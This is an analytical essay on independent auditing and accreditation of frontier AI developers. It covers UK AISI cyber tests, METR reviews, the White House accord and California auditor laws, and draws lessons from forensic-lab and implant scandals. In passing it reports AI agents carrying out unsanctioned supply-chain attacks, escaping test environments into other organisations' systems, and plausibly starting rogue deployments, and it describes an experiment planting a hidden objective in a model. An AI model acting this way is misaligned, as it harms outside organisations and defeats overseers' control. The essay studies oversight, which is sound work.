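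The paper has 48 authors, who don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. None lists a leading AI developer as a current employer, though Brundage, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe have all worked at OpenAI. Several authors have a more direct interest because they work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, or for a company that insures such systems. More auditing would probably bring these organisations more work. This interest doesn't make their reasoning wrong, and they know better than most people what current evaluations miss.

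### What outsiders have done so far

Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. Developers sometimes mentioned outside tests without naming the testers or explaining the method. Most tests examined a model once, and few looked at how the company made decisions. Even so, pre-release testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed.

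#### Cyber tests that supported OpenAI's rating

OpenAI rates its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for the risk that they could help carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both on its hardest simulated company network and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The network had hardened defences and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models broke in without human help in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

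The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating. A second opinion from people who don't sell the model is useful because a developer might be tempted to understate a danger that could delay a release, or to exaggerate it to make the model sound impressive.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute also ran the models with their safeguards off, which was the right way to find out what they can do. Finding out whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a customer from using the models this way would take a separate test with the safeguards on.

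Another outside evaluation points in the same direction. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of the security company's sets of tests. In one set, the models attack real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

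Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the labels don't match how difficult the tasks are for AI systems. A developer's statement that "our model solves only 30% of medium challenges" would be true but misleading. Readers need to know both the score and how the tester chose the tasks.

The British institute, AISI, has also tested what models do when they aren't told to attack. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. This kind of result depends more on the test's design than a break-in does, because a model might act differently if it mistook the simulation for real life, or real life for a simulation.

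Such testing carries risks. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work still to do. An outsider who asks for a model without safeguards also becomes responsible for containing it.

The institute's record weakens the argument that governments can't keep up, at least in testing models. It doesn't show that a public agency could audit a whole company, which would require months of reading internal records and interviewing staff.

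#### A correction to Anthropic

The clearest example of an outsider correcting a developer comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to help it review that argument.

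METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model internally. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that respondents to such surveys struggle to give accurate estimates. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

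Suppose 20 employees answer a survey and none thinks the model could do their job. At 95% confidence, as many as 14% of all such employees might still think so. If one of the 20 had left that question blank, the figure would rise to 15%. The small sample therefore matters much more than the miscount. The miscount is still worth reporting, because only someone with the underlying answers can find that kind of error.

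METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning that more surveys like the one Anthropic ran would not have fixed. Anthropic's argument was about models that fully automate research, but a model could greatly speed up AI research before reaching that point, which might contribute to the same danger.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. An auditor who only approved or rejected the conclusion would not have shown that METR's agreement depended on this other evidence. That matters because Anthropic may use the same argument for a stronger model, when the other evidence may no longer be reassuring.

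METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published one review of the original and another that took the expected changes into account. This is good practice because if outsiders publish only after the company has made corrections, the public doesn't learn how reliable the first draft was.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey, and left the underlying material out of its report. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. For a separate report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted version and described what Anthropic had removed from the public one. An outsider with that access can tell readers whether the missing passages would change their minds.

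Neither review could rule out dishonesty. When METR piloted this kind of review on an earlier Anthropic sabotage report in 2025, it had to assume that the company answered many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count the pilot among the first AAL-1 audits, which is a generous but fair description.

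#### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compares what METR learned from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than reviewing one developer's document. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

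METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try to, and whether existing safeguards gave them the opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

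That conclusion applies to models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the reassuring half of the conclusion may no longer hold by December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

The pilot went beyond a typical AAL-1 audit because METR had access to internal models and considered whole companies. It fell short of AAL-2 because METR depended heavily on information the companies chose to provide. Brundage and colleagues also recommend reviews after major events, and METR's later work is closer to these. METR says it has since investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

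### Who controls what outsiders can say

METR was unusually open about who decided what in its four-company pilot.

| Decision | The company's power | METR's power |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Could leave silently at any time before approving the release of its information | None to make a company stay |
| Releasing confidential facts | Could remove or anonymise its own | Could tell readers if it judged a removal highly relevant to its conclusions |
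| Wording the public report | Saw a draft a week before publication and could comment | Made the final decision |

Some of METR's earlier agreements gave companies the right to approve a report before publication. Giving up that right was a real concession, but the right to withdraw silently may protect a company even better. A developer that disliked the early findings could leave without anyone outside learning that it had taken part. The report names four participants, and a fifth could have joined and withdrawn. If companies tend to withdraw when the findings are bad, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

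The relationship also affected METR's choices. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each choice is defensible on its own, but a customer deciding between Claude and ChatGPT would have found a comparison more useful than almost anything else METR could have published.

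METR also depends on developers for access and tokens, which they have given it for both research and evaluations. Tokens are the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

#### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An outside evaluator also needs people inside the company who can explain the documents. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely such people can talk.

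OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute that and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

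Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. METR isn't a neutral witness, because it was a party to the communications and needs OpenAI's cooperation. A developer has good reason to enforce limits on confidential information, since auditors will get less of it if leaks go unpunished. But employees unsure of the limits will probably say less than the rules allow, and the auditor won't know what they left out.

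A written agreement could remove some of that uncertainty by stating who may speak to the auditor and about what, and by protecting them from punishment for it. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting concealment.

#### Anthropic's independent evaluations

Later that month, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models would create meaningful oversight. METR's experience suggests that an evaluator, however much access it gets, has little independence if the company can choose the questions, end the work quietly or block a critical finding.

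Anthropic has a fairly good record of letting evaluators publish unwelcome results, since METR was able to publish that its evidence was inadequate. But METR is only one evaluator, and Anthropic already had a working relationship with it. Letting an unfamiliar evaluator publish an unwelcome result would be a harder test.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, a different law from the state's AI Transparency Act, took effect in January 2026. As passed in 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators, though they can comply by reporting that they used none. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

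The law covers less than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. They judge that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from its code on marking content, fully covers the first three of these areas and partly covers the fourth.

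Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law by providing for annual audits. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release or how a company investigates accidents. But a company could pass its audit in January and release a very different model in February. Brundage and colleagues recommend additional reviews whenever a company releases a model or has a serious incident, and automatic monitoring for the settings that developers change from week to week.

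A compulsory audit can still examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit that gets some of its funding from technology companies, gives an example in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

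#### The White House accord

The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

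1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
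4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The second and fourth layers could make the third more useful. An outside auditor who finds a fault needs someone inside with the authority to fix it, and a board committee has more authority than a safety team that reports to the managers who want to release the product. But the auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the layers includes a step for making them public, so customers might learn only that an audit took place.

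Incidents reported by three signatories had recently shown why the first layer matters. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. The accord notes that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, and the companies promised to follow them whether or not that happens.

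It originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force then agreed on deadlines with the six companies, and the White House published them on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
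| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The order is slightly awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the companies have to finish the standards they will be judged against. The companies also write those standards themselves. Brundage and colleagues stress that an audit needs meaningful standards to measure a company against. An auditor that starts early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging companies against rules it had helped write.

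The accord doesn't specify when auditors must finish, what would qualify them, or how much they may see. One company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by giving the auditor three weeks with a finished model, and another by opening its records for a year.

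## Does accreditation make an outside checker reliable?

The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord doesn't settle what would make an auditor competent or independent. Laboratories and manufacturers faced this problem long ago and usually address it through accreditation, so that customers, courts and regulators don't each have to examine the checker.

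### The chain of trust

Accreditation starts with a written standard. For testing laboratories this is ISO/IEC 17025, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose current edition dates from 2017. An accreditation body then sends assessors to check whether a laboratory meets the standard. Britain has one such body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), while the United States has several, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

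Somebody also has to check the accreditation body. It follows a standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, and its counterparts in other countries periodically review its work. If they are satisfied, they treat its certificates as equivalent to their own, so a laboratory in Leeds doesn't need a separate assessment for every country where it has customers.

Certifiers, which check companies or products, are part of a similar chain. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, ANAB first accredited a certifier for that standard in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. A customer who relies on such a certificate trusts the AI company's account of itself, the certifier's reading of that account and ANAB's opinion of the certifier. ANAB's assessors examine how the certifier works and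 have no reason to test the AI company's chatbot.

### What assessors examine

ISO/IEC 17025 covers most of what can go wrong in a laboratory that is trying to do good work. Assessors look at:

- **Methods:** whether the laboratory has shown that its methods work on the kind of material it tests, and knows how uncertain the results are
- **Records:** whether another scientist could follow a case from the sample to the reported result
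- **Staff:** whether people have the training for the tests they do, and protection from pressure to reach a particular answer
- **Equipment:** whether instruments agree with a known reference
- **Proficiency tests:** how the laboratory performs on samples whose correct results an outside organisation knows.

The assessors watch people work and read some case files, but can't read them all. If 2% of a laboratory's files contain a serious mistake, an assessor who reads 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of them. Proficiency tests are similarly limited because they cover few samples and the analysts usually know they are being tested, unlike those who received Houston's fake cases.

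Accreditation is therefore evidence that a laboratory can do a certain kind of work properly. It doesn't promise that any single result is right.

Accreditation may not cover the test in question. A certificate is valid only with a separate document, the scope of accreditation, that lists the types of work the assessors approved. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2021) and *Certificate of Accreditation* (2023) for the public forensic laboratory in Washington, DC, both attest that it meets ISO/IEC 17025 in the field of "Forensic Testing". But when ANAB issued the later certificate, the laboratory's firearms unit still had no accreditation, according to WTOP's *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation* (2023). A defence lawyer could not have learned this from the certificate alone.

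### Washington's independent laboratory

Washington's Department of Forensic Sciences, which opened in 2012, was roughly the kind of laboratory the National Academy's committee had recommended three years earlier. It was a public body outside the police, and the law that created it required national accreditation.

The trouble started in the firearms unit, whose examiners had concluded that one gun fired the cartridge cases found at two murder scenes. Examiners working for the prosecution disagreed. WTOP's *New details* (2021) reports that federal prosecutors and the city's attorney general then hired a team of experts to investigate the unit. The team's findings reached a court in March 2021.

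On 2 April, ANAB (2021) suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation. In its letter, ANAB cited "credible evidence" that the laboratory had deliberately concealed information from its assessors and engaged in fraudulent behaviour. That evidence came from the outside team's report. ANAB withdrew the accreditation a month later.

A complaint about a mistaken match in the national ballistics database had offered an earlier chance to find the problem. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *Addendum Report of Complaint Inquiry Review* describes a January 2020 review of that complaint, in which the reviewers recommended no further action.

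The laboratory's director, Jenifer Smith, argued that the prosecutors' review did not meet the criteria for an audit. Criminal Legal News' *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Firearms Examination Unit Under Fire* also reports a complaint that the laboratory's scientific advisory board had asked for the underlying materials and not received them. That second complaint is fair, because the board couldn't judge the criticism without them. Prosecutors were not neutral either, since they relied on the laboratory's results in court. But none of this shows whether one gun or two fired the cartridges. If only an accredited body's audit had counted, the laboratory might have kept its accreditation longer.

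ANAB had the power to act on the fault, though it hadn't discovered it. The law required accreditation, so when ANAB withdrew it, all the laboratory's forensic work stopped, according to the DC Department of Forensic Sciences. That included DNA and drug testing, although the report had mostly concerned firearms. The city had to send evidence elsewhere. The biology and chemistry units regained accreditation in December 2023, more than two and a half years later, and the fingerprint unit followed in January 2025, according to *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences Latent Fingerprint* (DC Mayor's Office, 2025).

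FOX 5 DC's *DC's crime lab regains accreditations* reports that the laboratory is now fully accredited. It attributes the original loss of accreditation to weak legislation, a lack of resources, and prosecutors' decision to act outside the legal oversight structure. The first two are plausible causes of poor work. The third explains how the problem came to light, but the firearms results would probably not have been more accurate if prosecutors had stayed within that structure.

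### Accredited providers in England and Wales

England and Wales relied on accreditation even more heavily. In March 2012 the government closed the Forensic Science Service, the state-owned company that had done much of the police's laboratory work, because it was losing about £2 million a month. Police forces then bought tests from private companies or did the work themselves.

The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official, set the standards, which included accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, but had no legal power to enforce them. Many police forces missed the October 2017 deadline for accrediting their work on phones and computers, and continued the work without accreditation.

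Private companies had a stronger reason to comply, because police contracts usually required accreditation. Randox Testing Services, which tested blood and other samples for drugs, was accredited, but in January 2017 it told the police that somebody might have manipulated data at its Manchester laboratory. The police identified about 10,000 criminal cases that might be affected, roughly three-quarters of them traffic offences such as driving after taking drugs. Other laboratories retested samples where enough material remained, and courts overturned some convictions.

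The company reported the problem, which UKAS's assessors had not found. This isn't very surprising. An assessor can see whether a laboratory keeps the right records and whether they show that its quality checks succeeded. But if someone has altered the data behind those records, everything may look fine.

The state's laboratory, the Forensic Science Service, also had failures, so the use of private companies does not fully explain such failures. After the murder of ten-year-old Damilola Taylor in 2000, it missed blood on a suspect's shoe that a private competitor later found.

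Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 in response to Randox and years of requests from the regulator. The regulator can now investigate a provider whose work puts justice at risk and order it to stop until it has fixed the problem. A code with legal force took effect in October 2023. Breaking it isn't a crime, but courts may take a breach into account when they consider the evidence.

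This system keeps accreditation and mainly adds somebody who can act between an assessor's visits and doesn't depend on fees from the laboratories. The legal powers are too new for anyone to know whether another case like Randox would be found sooner.

### A certifier and a fraudulent manufacturer

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Under European rules, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a government has authorised to check medical devices. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to do this checking.

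TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*. PIP's staff could hide the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived, but they would have found it harder to explain invoices for the gel if the inspectors had checked the records.

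Surgeons noticed that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing. The French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the fraud and took the implants off the market. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison.

TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim and that its job was to review PIP's quality system. The European court partly agreed, holding that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all the necessary steps once it had evidence of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

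If the certifier did roughly what the rules required, changing who paid it would not have been enough to prevent the fraud, because even an independent inspector can be fooled if it announces every visit. Letting companies choose their certifier also matters, because a company with dozens to choose from needs only one that is easy to satisfy. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a dangerous artificial hip and found notified bodies willing to help it onto the European market.

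The European Union now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples. It also made it harder to become a notified body, which left too few of them to process all the certificates under the new rules. In 2023 the EU had to postpone its deadlines by several years to prevent shortages of medical devices.

### Why the assessors missed all three

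Accreditors or certifiers missed the fault in all three cases. Experts working for prosecutors found it in Washington, the company reported it in Manchester, and surgeons and a public regulator exposed PIP. All three cases involved alleged or proven concealment, which is hard to detect for an assessor who relies on the organisation's own records.

These cases can't show how well accreditation works on average, because the mistakes it prevents, such as when an assessor makes a laboratory calibrate an instrument properly, never become scandals. Assessors look for exactly the kind of problems that Houston's old police laboratory had, including poorly trained staff and inadequate records. Accreditation probably prevents a lot of careless work but much less dishonesty.

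Both problems could arise in AI auditing. A careless auditor might use a test that was in the model's training data, and a good accreditation scheme could catch that. The scheme would be less likely to catch an auditor who softens a finding to keep a client.

### What California and Virginia have enacted

#### California's two laws

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the final texts. SB 813 creates a scheme for recognising expert auditors, known as independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates one for registering everyone who carries out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

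| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | An optional designation for expert auditors | A public register that auditors must join |
| When | The agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028 | The register opens by 1 January 2029, and unregistered audits are illegal from that date |
| Check on competence | The agency must consider the applicant's staff, methods and independence | None before registration, but each audit team must have the necessary skills |
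| Payment by the audited company | Allowed at market rates, if it doesn't depend on the result | Allowed, if reasonable |
| Later checks | Annual reports to the agency and legislature; possible suspension | Complaints from the public; possible removal |
| Duty on developers to hire an auditor | None | None |

Neither law sets a safety standard for AI systems. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a tougher one for best practice. The enacted version directs the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups.

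To register under AB 1405, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information, including any accreditation it holds, a description of up to 500 words, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims it makes about accuracy. The register will help people find out who an auditor is, but registration is much less rigorous than accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 because nobody visits or tests the auditor.

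The duties after registration are more demanding. Auditors may not check their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls can't also audit them. Auditors must tell the client what they could not examine, including any gaps in access, and keep their evidence for ten years. They may not retaliate against staff who report misconduct. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

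The legislature weakened one of AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars an individual from seeking or accepting a job while the audit is under way. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report and start work at the developer days later, provided they hadn't discussed the job before finishing. People who had significant responsibility for a system at a developer must still wait 12 months after leaving before they can audit it.

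Neither law requires the auditor or the client to publish the report. But under SB 813, an audit against a standard identified through the scheme is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit claiming that an AI system harmed somebody. That gives developers a reason to seek an audit, and possibly to prefer a lenient one.

#### Virginia's study

The February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have set up a state licence for independent verification organisations. The law that the governor signed in April only orders a study.

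The law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to decide whether a framework for these organisations is feasible. The commission must examine licensing, and whether a state agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the requirement by describing the law as directing the commission to "investigate and recommend legislation" on licensing.

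#### A federal proposal

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that goes further than either state. A federal centre would set auditors' qualifications, license them and be able to revoke their licences. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises the draft in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of the California bill. If Congress passed the draft, the licence would matter more than California's register because those developers could not comply without a licensed auditor.

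### Accreditation by accountants and an insurer

Private organisations are moving faster than the states. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a joint offering for companies that sell AI agents. It combines two checks:

- **SOC 2:** an accountant examines a company's controls, for example over the security of customers' data.
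- **AIUC-1:** an auditor certifies an AI agent against a standard for security, safety and reliability, with technical tests that are repeated every quarter.

Combining accountants' audits with technical tests makes sense because accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, while the tests show how the agent behaves. Quarterly tests also suit products that change between annual audits.

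Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance. AIUC also developed the AIUC-1 standard, with partners including the non-profit research organisation MITRE. C2PA similarly develops a standard and approves products under it, but it doesn't insure them.

The insurance may make AIUC stricter, because AIUC could have to pay for the damage if it certifies and insures a dangerous agent. But this works only for harms that lead to insurance claims. A student falsely accused because of a detector's error may never sue, in which case the insurer would pay nothing. AIUC also earns money by selling certificates, and it would have few customers if few agents could meet its standard.

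### Who qualifies under the White House accord

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells audits, and Fortune disclosed that the firm provides the kind of service she recommends.

Her reading of the accord is right, whatever her interest in it. The deadlines the White House published a month later didn't fill the gap. The companies must engage auditors a year before California's criteria are due and two years before its register opens.

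Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of each assessor's quality, with accreditation where appropriate. Most of these would help customers compare auditors. They would also favour firms that already hold accreditation, such as Schellman, over a university group or a new non-profit. But Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, a less convenient position for an accounting firm.

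In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic called for laws that would require it and its largest competitors to use evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluators would be largely free to publish their criticisms, and public or pooled funding could make them less dependent on individual companies. Anthropic also suggested exploring licences for evaluators. A pooled fund would address one weakness of both California laws, which let the client pay.

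### The case for and against a gatekeeper

#### Standards that are too weak

An accrediting body needs standards to judge auditors against. According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on AB 1405 that the register was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards. The Chamber warned that the register would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". Many of its members would rather not pay for audits, but it has a point about standards. Illinois will require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for AI.

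The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) states that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, even with plenty of research and guidance. An assessor could meet a standard that requires excellent record-keeping and still draw confident conclusions from poor tests.

Official registration can make a weak check look stronger than it is. AB 1405 requires auditors to display their registration number on all their advertising. It also requires the agency's website to state that registration isn't an endorsement, but most customers will see the advertising and never visit the website.

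Waiting for good standards also has a downside. Auditors are already working, and professions often develop their standards by discovering what goes wrong in practice. A register that requires auditors to disclose their methods and the limits of their access could help them develop standards, as long as nobody mistakes registration for proof of competence.

#### Capture

Most people who know enough to write the rules work for AI companies or used to. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they share an interest in cheap audits and limited access for auditors. Auditors might also support expensive requirements that keep out new competitors.

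SB 813 requires the criteria to be published, which makes capture easier to spot. Publishing how often designated auditors give unfavourable conclusions would also help, but the bill doesn't require it.

#### Scarce experts and small organisations

AI developers already hire many of the people who could audit them, so any strict qualification will leave few eligible auditors. The EU's experience with medical devices shows how quickly such a shortage can create a backlog. If an audit is compulsory and few auditors qualify, the government must delay the products or relax the rules.

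Fees could exclude small organisations even when they have the expertise. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill lets the agency set fees high enough to recover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split the lower estimate equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but for a small non-profit it could be most of an employee's salary. The final scheme may be cheaper, and the agency could use public money to keep fees lower.

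Different rules in several states would add to the burden. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told California's legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own schemes and that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice. Auditors would face the same problem. However, SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept similar audits where feasible.

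#### Open criticism without a licence

Nemecek and colleagues, METR and the defence expert who examined New York's DNA software all did useful checks without an official licence. In Washington, the director of an accredited laboratory tried to dismiss criticism, whether or not it was accurate, on the grounds that the critics' review wasn't a proper audit. Strict licensing would make it easier to dismiss critics this way.

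California's definition doesn't cover most independent research. A newspaper that submits old articles to a watermark detector isn't examining the developer's internal controls, so it shouldn't need to register. It is less clear whether an organisation like METR would need to. If it reviews internal safety procedures that California law requires, it may be conducting a covered audit even though it considers its work research.

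A licence is easier to justify when the public can't repeat the check. Readers can judge an experiment on public data by its method, whoever did it. If an auditor has read confidential files and reports only that everything is in order, readers must rely mostly on the auditor's competence and independence. An open market would not necessarily favour good auditors then, because clients may prefer bad ones.

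#### Testing the auditors

A better accreditation scheme would depend less on paperwork and more on whether the auditor finds faults. This is simple to test for watermark detectors, because the accreditation body could give auditors a detector with a known error rate and see how accurately they measure it.

Behaviour is harder to test, but researchers at Anthropic have tried something similar. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers. An accreditation body could use planted faults like this as a proficiency test, though it would have to keep changing them so auditors couldn't learn the answers.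 The experiment was too small to rank the teams' abilities, but it suggests that even a well-qualified auditor may miss a serious fault if the developer gives it only the access a customer has.

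## How third-party custody of AI detectors could work

Customer-level access is often enough to measure a watermark detector's error rate, though it may not be enough to find a serious fault in an AI model. A custodian may therefore need to hold less than people assume. There are at least five ways to involve outsiders, which differ in who has the key, who answers queries and who deals with complaints.

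An invented case helps compare them. A university suspects that a chatbot wrote a student's 600-word essay (about 800 tokens). It submits the essay for checking, the result is positive, and the student appeals.

### Measuring the error rate without the key

Suppose the university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which carry a watermark, and the detector finds 80 of those. The developer advertises a false positive rate of 1%, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure, and the true rate could be 3%.

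| | True rate 1% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Unmarked essays flagged | 9 | 27 |
| All flags | 89 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 25% |

A disciplinary panel that thinks one flag in ten is wrong will treat students differently from a panel that knows it is one in four. Having the key would not tell the panel which is true. Someone has to run the detector on unmarked essays and count the false alarms, and the university can do that through the developer's ordinary service. With 1,000 unmarked essays, it should get about 10 false alarms if the rate is 1% and about 30 if it is 3%, a gap large enough that chance will rarely make one rate look like the other.

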